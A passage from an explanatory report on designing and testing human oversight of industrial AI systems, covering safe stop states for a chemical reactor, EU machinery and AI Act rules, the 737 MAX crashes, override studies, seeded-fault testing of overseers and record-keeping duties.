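or 0.24 °C a minute. As the reaction speeds up, the first ten degrees take

5 / (0.24 × ln 2) ≈ 30 minutes,

and each further ten degrees take half as long as the ten before. The reactor reaches 95 °C after 45 minutes and 105 °C less than eight minutes later. (The sum ignores the material the reaction uses up, which would slow it down eventually.) A button that simply switches everything off would therefore start an accident.

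The right safe state depends on what has gone wrong:

| Situation | Safe state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI software crashes | The ordinary controller holds the present setting | The setting was sound a minute ago |
| The engineer doubts a setting already in force | The controller returns to the last proven setting | Holding would preserve the error |
| Two thermometers disagree | The feed stops and the cooling continues | Nobody knows the real temperature |
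| The temperature rises despite full cooling | An automatic system adds a chemical that stops the reaction | Losing the batch is better than losing the vessel |

In the third case the feed has to stop first, so that unreacted material can't build up. A chemist has to work out these states for each product, and some products will need a different one at each stage of the batch.

The reactor should have two separate stop controls. One disconnects the AI and leaves the batch running, and the other takes the reactor to its safe state. If engineers can only disconnect an AI system they doubt by shutting down the reactor at a cost of €50,000, they will leave the system running for too long. The vial line is simpler, because sealed vials can wait. The inspector can stop the line and hold back every vial the system has passed since its last successful test.

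### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's most detailed rules on stopping are in Annex III of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. Its rules on control systems will therefore apply well before the AI requirements that the Commission must add by August 2028. The control-system rules cover machines such as robots and perhaps the vial line. They don't bind the reactor's designers if the recommender falls under pressure equipment law, but the designers could still choose to follow them.

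Every machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stopping must take priority over starting. Normally the machine then cuts the energy to its moving parts. Where that is impractical, the control system must monitor the stopped condition and maintain it. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode and act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, which suggests that a provider should not rely on a stop button to make up for an unreliable AI system.

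Extra rules apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and they must record data on safety-related decisions. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

For all control systems, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot could learn a faster route between two conveyor belts, but it couldn't learn to pass closer to people than the manufacturer allowed, and the operator couldn't permit it to.

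The regulation's definitions don't cover "self-evolving". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning among the products that must have third-party assessment. A camera system that stops changing after training arguably doesn't evolve. The general principles of Annex III support this reading, because under them manufacturers must assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour over its lifecycle. But an authority could also argue that legislators had in mind exactly this kind of network, one that learned its safety function from data. A manufacturer should settle the question with a notified body before designing the product around either answer.

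For autonomous mobile machines, such as a driverless truck that carries drums across the plant, the regulation describes a *supervisory function*. A supervisor receives information remotely and can only order the truck to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The truck must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. The supervisor needn't watch all the time, because the regulation defines supervision as "non permanent" surveillance. The truck's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when it is carrying out a supervisor's order. The truck must also work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both.

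The supervisor therefore has less power than Article 14 might suggest, because they can halt the truck but can't order it to drive on past a person it has detected. The function may allow remote orders only when the supervisor can see the truck's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices work. This looks like a drafting mistake, since read literally it would block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when the supervisor may want one most. A sensible designer would make the truck stop by itself as soon as the picture is lost.

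### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, although the pilots had the means to override the automation. The system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, it responded to a high angle between the wings and the oncoming air by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. A reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to trigger it, as the US National Transportation Safety Board explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

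Pilots could move the stabiliser back electrically with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. They could also disconnect the electric motor with two cutout switches, but then they had to move the stabiliser by hand.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain disconnected the motor with the cutout switches, then reconnected it. When the problem returned almost immediately, the captain disconnected the motor again, and the crew finished the flight by hand.

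On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew also used the cutout switches, after MCAS had pushed the nose down twice. But the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, and that they turned the system back on. The flight recorder shows that the crew made two brief electric corrections about 32 seconds before impact. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

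Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, act at once and follow a memorised procedure. US certification guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing checked them in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The crews had to work out which procedure to follow amid these alerts.

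The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. The board worked from preliminary accident reports and said in a statement that it had not analysed the crews' actions. Its findings are therefore good evidence of how Boeing and the regulator assessed the design, but they don't establish how much the crews' decisions contributed to the accidents.

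MCAS cancelled the pilots' corrections every few seconds, which is the strongest argument for the reactor's designers to make overrides last. The cutout switches also disabled the electric motor, which the Ethiopian crew needed to recover, so a switch that disconnects the reactor's AI must leave the engineer in full control of the powered cooling valves. Pressing "stop" in a quiet control room, on a day when everyone expects the test, shows only that the button works. A test of the stop function should therefore begin with a realistic cause, such as a drifting thermometer, and include all the alarms it would set off.

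### When overriding makes things worse

People also override systems that are right. In Alibaba's warehouses, packers get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and in what order to fill it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that packing took longer as a result. Some packers had information the algorithm lacked and had a better solution. Others found the instructions too difficult or didn't want to follow them exactly.

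The researchers then changed the algorithm to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box and adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. An override can thus be a sign that the instruction was impractical. If engineers keep refusing changes of half a degree because each one requires ten minutes of extra checks, the supplier should make the system recommend fewer changes.

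People also override algorithms when making stock decisions. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers kept postponing orders that an algorithm recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. At a car parts retailer, merchants' overrides of a decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profits on products with growing sales, for which past data were probably a poorer guide, but lowered profits on mature and declining products.

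The most detailed evidence comes from the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set prices and managers can override them with larger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of these overrides. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and included only the half of the overrides that a profit forecast ranked lowest. Blocking them cut revenue by 60% but raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have lost money.

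The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides. For the products that managers had wanted to change, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. Profit fell when the blocked overrides were in the better half of the forecast's ranking. It seemed to rise when they were in the worse half, though that increase could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues suggest that managers have information about fashion trends that the algorithm lacks, but apply the same discount in every country even where demand differs.

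None of these experiments took place in a process plant, and a plant would probably never block its engineers' overrides at random. A bad override at Zalando loses some profit, but blocking an override at the reactor could prevent an engineer from stopping an accident. A plant therefore shouldn't let a forecast of override quality decide whether the engineer may act.

The plant can still treat overrides differently by direction. Operators should not need to give a reason for moving the reactor towards its safe state, but an override that makes it hotter than the AI recommends could require a short explanation and a second person's agreement. The explanation lets the plant tell useful knowledge ("a crew is working on the cooling pump") from habit ("we always run this product at 84"). Override rates alone can't separate the two, because a high rate may come from a bad system or from stubborn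 staff.

### Interlocks and the order of authority

Some overrides should be impossible. An *interlock* is an automatic safeguard that blocks an action or forces a stop when conditions are unsafe, such as a device that shuts off the reactor's feed at 95 °C. It protects against an engineer who is mistaken, hurried or under pressure to finish the batch, so it fails in its purpose if that engineer can switch it off. The European Union requires that the protective devices on machines "not be easy to by-pass", and operators at nuclear plants likewise can't cancel an automatic shutdown halfway.

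Operators should be unable to override an interlock only if its action is safe even when it acts by mistake, and if no single fault can trigger or disable it. MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, met neither condition, because a single faulty sensor could trigger it and pushing the nose down is not safe near the ground. Everyone on board would have been safer if the crews had been able to turn MCAS off permanently, but that is not a reason to let operators override interlocks that meet both conditions.

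Engineers often meet the second condition with three sensors and a majority vote. If each thermometer independently has a 1% chance of reading far too low when the interlock is needed, the chance that at least two do so is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. The same sum applies to readings that are far too high, so false shutdowns become rarer too. The benefit disappears if all three thermometers share a fault, such as a wrong calibration.

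The interlock should also be simpler than the system it guards. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The plant then doesn't have to prove that the AI will never recommend 100 °C, because the interlock will cut off the feed first.

For the reactor, the order of authority could look like this, with the highest first:

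| Who or what | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock and emergency stop | Take the reactor to its safe state | Restart it |
| Shift engineer | Choose any setting up to 85 °C; disconnect the AI | Disable the interlock or raise its limit |
| AI system | Change the setting by up to 2 °C, with approval where the plant requires it | Replace a setting the engineer has fixed |
| Ordinary controller | Hold the setting in force | Choose a new one, except the programmed fallback |

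The interlock and the emergency stop can share the top row because both trigger the safe state, and neither can cancel the other. After a stop, the engineer restarts the reactor only once the cause is clear, and the AI stays disconnected until the engineer reconnects it. Otherwise, its first recommendation after the restart could repeat the one that caused the problem.

Technicians sometimes have to disable an interlock to test or repair it. When a machine must run without a protective device, the Machinery Regulation in principle requires a special mode that disables all other modes. Dangerous functions then work only while a person keeps operating the control, and only under reduced-risk conditions. A chemical plant could adapt this by giving the bypass key to someone outside the shift, setting a time limit on the bypass, and keeping the AI disconnected until the interlock works again.

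An ordinary interlock doesn't conflict with Article 14, which covers only the output of high-risk AI systems. But if the interlock itself uses AI, as a gas detector might, and the high-risk duties apply, point (d) would seem to give the overseer a right to override its alarm. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave room for a provider to refuse that right where an override would expose people to gas, and the provider should refuse it. Stopping a protective AI system under point (e) can also leave people unprotected, so if someone halts the gas detector, the equipment it guards should shut down as well.

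## Testing whether the human check catches errors

A lasting override and a safe stop help only if the engineer notices that something is wrong. Most rules on human oversight are based on the assumption that people will. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance papers and manuals. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to test, before adopting an algorithm, whether its staff can oversee it.

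Green reviews the research and concludes that people mostly can't provide the protection these rules are meant to provide. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from an algorithm's advice, but they typically make worse decisions when they do, for instance by detaining defendants it recommended releasing. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also argues that an untested human check does harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe to adopt and shifts the blame from the managers who chose it to the staff who use it.

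Green would therefore presume that human oversight is ineffective "unless proven otherwise", and would require proof from whoever proposes to rely on it. This proof would come first from laboratory experiments on laypeople, then from experiments on the practitioners who will use the algorithm, and then from monitoring after adoption. Walter (2023) applies a similar standard to the AI Act and would use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, proposes testing every high-risk application to see whether people follow good advice and correct bad advice.

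### Replies to the criticism

People sometimes catch a machine's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites examples, and Green mentions a child welfare office whose staff overrode many errors made by a risk-scoring tool. In the Siemens circuit-board experiment, workers with heat maps overruled almost all the wrong outputs. These cases weaken the claim that oversight generally fails, but they don't show whether the engineers at a particular chemical plant can catch errors.

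Green's evidence also comes largely from courts, police forces and welfare offices, where people can disagree about which decision was right. A laboratory can establish whether a vial is cracked, which makes oversight easier to test but not necessarily easier to do. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

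The most practical objection to testing is cost. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. This is cheap, but the auditor may approve an arrangement that doesn't work. In the second, researchers run an experiment and count the errors overseers catch while monitoring the system for a set time. This gives real evidence of whether oversight works, but it requires specialists, and the results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with experiments where the checklist leaves doubt.

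In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychology and law researchers, calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve". It proposes defining what the overseer is there to do, then designing the system, training and working conditions around that purpose.

Article 14 will require that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, from December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I), but it doesn't prescribe a test. Green's presumption therefore goes further than the law, but it is still the right starting point for a dangerous process. Process engineers already treat other safeguards this way and wouldn't rely on an untested emergency shutdown. A plant can keep an unproven human check as an extra precaution, but should give it no credit in a risk estimate.

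### Sensitivity and threshold

A test has to count both the errors an inspector catches and the correct verdicts they challenge. *Signal detection theory* combines these two counts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a framework for decisions based on imperfect evidence.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They distinguish *sensitivity*, how well a person can detect errors, from *response bias*, how much evidence of an error the person needs to perceive before reporting it.

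Suppose the vial manufacturer takes 1,000 AI verdicts and has a laboratory establish that 20 of them are wrong. An inspector who doesn't know the laboratory's results then reviews all 1,000:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector challenges the verdict | 14 | 49 |
| Inspector accepts the verdict | 6 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The *hit rate* is the share of errors the inspector catches, *H* = 14/20 = 0.70. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct verdicts the inspector challenges, *F* = 49/980 = 0.05. The measure of sensitivity, called *d′* ("d-prime"), is

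*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) = 0.52 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.2.

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Someone who challenges verdicts at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their *d′* is 0. This inspector's *d′* of 2.2 means they can tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well.

Even so, six errors remain, and only 14 of the 63 challenges (22%) are justified. That share is low mainly because errors are rare, so it does not show that the inspector is too suspicious. With 49 correct verdicts for every wrong one, even a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

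The same inspector could get quite different results by changing only the threshold. With *d′* held constant, the standard model gives these figures:

| How readily the inspector challenges | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct verdicts challenged (of 980) | Challenges that are justified | Best if a missed error is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 10 | 15 | 40% | 5 |
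| As in the example | 14 | 49 | 22% | 15 |
| Readily | 18 | 184 | 9% | 75 |

The last column follows from a formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. The inspector should challenge a verdict once the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong verdict as with a right one, where

β = (980 / 20) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error).

If a missed error is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 3.3, which is roughly this inspector's threshold. Missing a glass particle in an injection is surely more than 15 times as bad as taking a second look at a sound vial, so for that kind of error the factory should want the inspector to challenge more readily, even though more of the challenges would be unfounded.

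Overall accuracy can hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two kinds of AI support may produce equal performance while moving people's thresholds differently, so that they make different mistakes. In the lung X-ray experiment described earlier, the heat maps seem to have mainly moved the radiologists' threshold, since *d′*, calculated from their average rates, was about 0.8 without heat maps and 0.9 with them.

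A factory can use the two measures to choose a remedy. If sensitivity is low, the inspector may need better light, a better display, more training or more time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces, too little viewing time and lapses of attention among the reasons overseers miss what they should see. Telling the inspector to be stricter mostly moves the threshold rather than raising sensitivity.

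The factory should also calculate the hit rate separately for each kind of error. Suppose 12 of the 20 wrong verdicts rejected good vials and eight passed defective ones. An inspector who caught all 12 wrong rejections but only two of the defective vials would still score 70%, and the six defective vials the inspector missed could reach patients.

### How many seeded faults a test needs

In ordinary work, nobody knows which verdicts are wrong, and wrong ones may be too rare to measure how often the overseer catches them. A factory can solve both problems by slipping known errors, called *seeded faults*, into the work.

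If an overseer misses a share *m* of such faults, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10%, the chance of catching 29 in a row is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

or just under 5%. If the overseer does catch all 29, the factory can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 faults without a miss. The test has to be longer if the factory allows one miss:

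| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no miss | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Short tests are weak evidence, because an overseer who catches ten out of ten faults might still miss a quarter of all faults in the long run. A perfect score also makes *d′* infinite, so statisticians add half a hit to the number of hits and one fault to the number of faults. If an overseer catches 29 out of 29 faults, the corrected hit rate is 29.5/30, or 98.3%.

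The risk calculation for the reactor assumed that the engineer misses one hazardous recommendation in ten, which the plant can feasibly test. If it puts a deliberate fault in one of every 20 recommendations, an engineer who sees 48 recommendations in a shift meets about 2.4 of these faults. The engineer would meet 29 in about 12 shifts and 299 in about 125. Four engineers could reach 299 sooner by pooling their results, but a good average might hide one engineer who misses many faults.

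A seeded fault must not be able to do harm. At the reactor, the software could discard the seeded setting whatever the engineer answers, reveal the test at once and then display the real recommendation. A separate controller should block the seeded setting from reaching the reactor, so that a bug in the test can't heat the vessel. Fake thermometer readings should be tested in a simulator, because faking one during a live reaction would dangerously hide the true state of the plant from the engineer. The vial manufacturer can put coded defective vials on the line, provided that staff count every one back out before the batch leaves.

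The statistics apply only to faults like the seeded ones. An engineer who rejects 29 absurd settings, such as 140 °C, hasn't shown that they would notice a plausible setting of 84 °C based on a drifting thermometer. The plant should take its seeded faults from real incidents, near misses and errors the provider found while testing the model.

### Fictitious weapons in real baggage

Airports have used seeded faults on a large scale for many years. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to report it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the method is meant to make threats appear more often, give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measure their performance.

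The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, regulates the method in detail. The machine must not signal that a fictitious image is coming, and must then show the screener whether they found the image, missed it or raised a false alarm. Screeners log in individually, and the system must be able to store each person's responses for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the approved image collections. A chemical plant has no such official collection and would have to build its own.

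Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The tests were taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and images appeared in 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. To find out, they measured *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance.

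About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. At 2.4 seeded faults a shift, a reactor engineer would need about 90 shifts to see that many. The number needed could well differ at a reactor, since it depends on how hard the faults are and how much the engineers differ, but a manager shouldn't discipline anyone on the basis of a dozen results.

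The method also became less informative over time. Average hit rates rose, perhaps because the screeners had improved or had come to know the images, and the scores then bunched together near the top. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first six months but 189 in the last six. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

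The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores on the projected images also did better in these tests, so the scores measure a real skill. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the projected images. One reason may be that the projected images are easier, since screeners in an earlier study thought that about a third of them looked artificial. Someone who catches 90% of seeded faults may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones.

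Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can mislead screeners, who may assume that a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contained no test image. At the reactor, an engineer who learns that a strange recommendation was not a test must still treat it as a possible error. Occasional covert tests help because they show people that the danger isn't limited to the test items the software inserts.

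### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it appears less often. Researchers have found this *low-prevalence effect* in students searching for letters on a screen, and in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible causes. People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner, may want more evidence before calling something a target, or may be less drawn to the features that identify a target.

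Becker and colleagues report that the effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, or used eye tracking to show them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Results are mixed on whether a second reader helps. The effect is a problem for anyone overseeing a good AI system, because errors become rarer as the system improves.

Seeded faults help people find real ones. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less, so the students hadn't simply started guessing.

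A later experiment suggested that the benefit came mostly from the impression that targets were more common, rather than from the feedback. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Seeding only cracked vials might therefore do little to help an inspector find glass particles. The participants were students searching simple displays, so the size of the benefit in a factory is unknown.

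A seeding programme therefore changes the performance it measures. An inspector who catches 95% of faults while the factory is seeding them may catch fewer once the seeding stops, so the factory should keep seeding for as long as it relies on the result.

Announced tests distort the result further. An engineer who knows that the next hour is a test expects faults, looks harder for them, and has a reason to do well. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which filming people during a search improved their detection overall but didn't remove the low-prevalence effect. A simulator session in which eight of 40 recommendations are wrong is good training, but it can't measure how the same engineer performs at four in the morning after months without an error. The plant should treat a score from an announced test as an upper limit. For its main measurement, the plant can tell the engineers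 that it seeds faults without telling them when.

### What an override rate can't show

Many organisations already count how often staff override an AI system, because the number is easy to get. Some developers cite overrides as a sign that people are in control. Green notes that European data protection guidance takes the opposite case as a warning sign, treating a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Neither inference is safe. Three plants could each record ten overrides in 1,000 recommendations:

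| | AI errors | Errors caught | Sound outputs refused | Overrides | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, attentive engineer | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Poor AI, inattentive engineer | 60 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 54 |
| Good AI, engineer who objects to the wrong things | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three have an override rate of 1%, but their hit rates are 90%, 10% and zero. An override rate close to zero is just as ambiguous. In Durham, England, police officers frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. That may well be right, but frequent agreement doesn't prove it, because officers would also frequently agree with an accurate tool.

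A minimum number of overrides would make matters worse, because engineers would meet it by rejecting sound recommendations. Green argues that an organisation should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction before anyone will trust it.

A change in the override rate is still worth investigating, and seeded faults make it easier to interpret. If overrides halve while the engineers still catch 90% of the seeded faults, the AI system has probably improved. If they catch only 50%, the engineers have probably stopped checking.

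### When to test again

A test result holds for one version of the system, one group of people and one way of working. Langer, Lazar and Baum name updates to the AI system and changes of staff as possible reasons to repeat a test, but leave open how often to do so. For a plant, these events should trigger a new one:

- The provider updates the model. The new version may make different errors, so the plant needs new seeded faults as well as a new test.
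- An overseer is new, or returns after a long absence. A colleague's good score is no evidence about this person.
- The work changes, for example through a redesigned screen, a longer shift, an extra reactor to watch or a new product.
- The AI system's accuracy drifts because the raw material, the instruments or the lighting has changed.

Overseers can't be relied on to report the last of these. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told the participants the system was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

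The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided judgements didn't get significantly worse, but many then replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. In the last ten cases they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is a reason to test the advice that engineers should choose a setting before seeing the recommendation, instead of assuming it works at every plant.

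The decline in this experiment was much faster than most real drift, and many of the participants had little experience. The experiment is still good evidence that a plant needs to measure the AI system's accuracy separately, for example by comparing a weekly sample of its outputs with laboratory results. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect such changes.

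Schlicker and colleagues also propose two standards for oversight. It succeeds by the first if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and by the second if they at least do no worse than the person alone. Once the AI had become unreliable, the participants met the first standard but failed the second, because they did worse than they would have without it. A plant that compares its engineers' results only with the AI's could miss this failure, so it should also have them judge some cases unaided.

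Continuous seeding can also provide a trigger for an investigation. Suppose the plant seeds 30 faults a month and its engineers normally miss 10%, or three. They would miss seven or more by chance in only about one month in 40, so seven misses are a good reason to investigate. However, this rule is slow to detect smaller changes. If the true miss rate doubled to 20%, the engineers would miss seven or more in only about 40% of months, and the plant might not notice for three months. It could react sooner by seeding more faults or by adding up the misses over several months.

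## Keeping the records that show compliance

If engineers miss seven seeded faults in a month, someone has to find out why, and that can mean reconstructing decisions made weeks earlier. An inspector checking compliance or an investigator after an accident has the same task. A log entry that gives only a time and an outcome, such as "14:12, rejected", is of little use to any of them.

### Rebuilding one decision

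*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion thread on a European Commission website, begins with a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the doctor saw, which model version produced the advice, what confidence score it displayed, what other information was available, and whether the doctor could still intervene. In a reply, Royce Priem points out that some of these facts last longer than others. What the doctor saw and whether the doctor could still intervene exist only at that moment, and nobody can recover them later if the software doesn't record them then.

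The reactor display's trend chart has the same problem. It draws on a database, and if a technician later corrects a faulty thermometer's readings there, the chart will no longer show what the engineer saw. The software should therefore store the values it displayed.

Here is an invented record of one rejected recommendation:

| Field | Entry | Entered by |
|---|---|---|
| Time shown | 14 September 2028, 14:10:05 | Software |
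| Model version | 3.2.1 | Software |
| Output shown | Raise the setting from 75 to 77 °C | Software |
| Explanation shown | 13:40 laboratory sample: 71% conversion, target 78% | Software |
| Confidence shown | 91% | Software |
| Temperature the AI used | 75.0 °C (thermometer 1) | Software |
| Other data on the screen | 80.1 °C (thermometer 2); cooling water removing 57 kW, 40 kW expected | Software |
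| Engineer's choice before seeing the output | Hold, at 14:09:31 | Engineer |
| Decision | Rejected at 14:12:47, after 2 minutes 42 seconds | Engineer |
| Could the engineer still stop the change? | Yes, the old setting was in force | Software |
| Who decided | Engineer 14, tested on version 3.2.1 | Software |
| Reason | "Cooling load too high for 75 °C. Thermometer 1 may read low." Typed at 14:31 | Engineer |
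| Seeded fault? | No | Software |
| Follow-up | Feed stopped at 14:13; thermometer 1 found to read 5 °C low; provider informed the next day | Shift supervisor |

An investigator can tell from this record that the recommendation made sense for a reactor at 75 °C, so the error began in the thermometer. The engineer probably caught it because the second thermometer's reading and the cooling figure were also on the screen. If the record contained only the word "rejected", the investigator couldn't rule out that the engineer rejects every recommendation.

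The engineer typed the reason 18 minutes after the decision, because a compulsory text box could delay a safe choice. But Mototsugu Shiraki, another contributor to the thread, warns that people can rewrite their reasons afterwards to fit the outcome. The investigator can at least use the time of entry to judge how much weight the reason deserves.

### Who owes which record

The AI Act divides record-keeping duties between the provider and the deployer. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

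| Article | Who owes it | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Supply clear instructions for use, including the oversight measures |
| 17 | Provider | Run a documented quality management system |
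| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, inform the provider, and suspend use if there is a risk |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

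Many online copies of the Act predate the July 2026 amendments, so anyone drafting procedures should work from a current text, such as law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks additions in green and deletions in red.

Before the system goes on sale, the provider must prepare technical documentation that includes an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, along with signed and dated test reports. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. It is written for authorities and notified bodies, so the chemical plant has no automatic right to read it. The plant does receive the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and known risks, help the plant interpret the output, and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs. If the plant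 wants the test reports, it should ask for them in the purchase contract.

Small and medium-sized providers may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amending law, the Omnibus simplified documentation duties for these providers and for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. EU legislators reasoned that small mid-caps face similar administrative burdens. The simplified form doesn't reduce the danger of a small supplier's reactor system, and Article 14 still applies to it in full.

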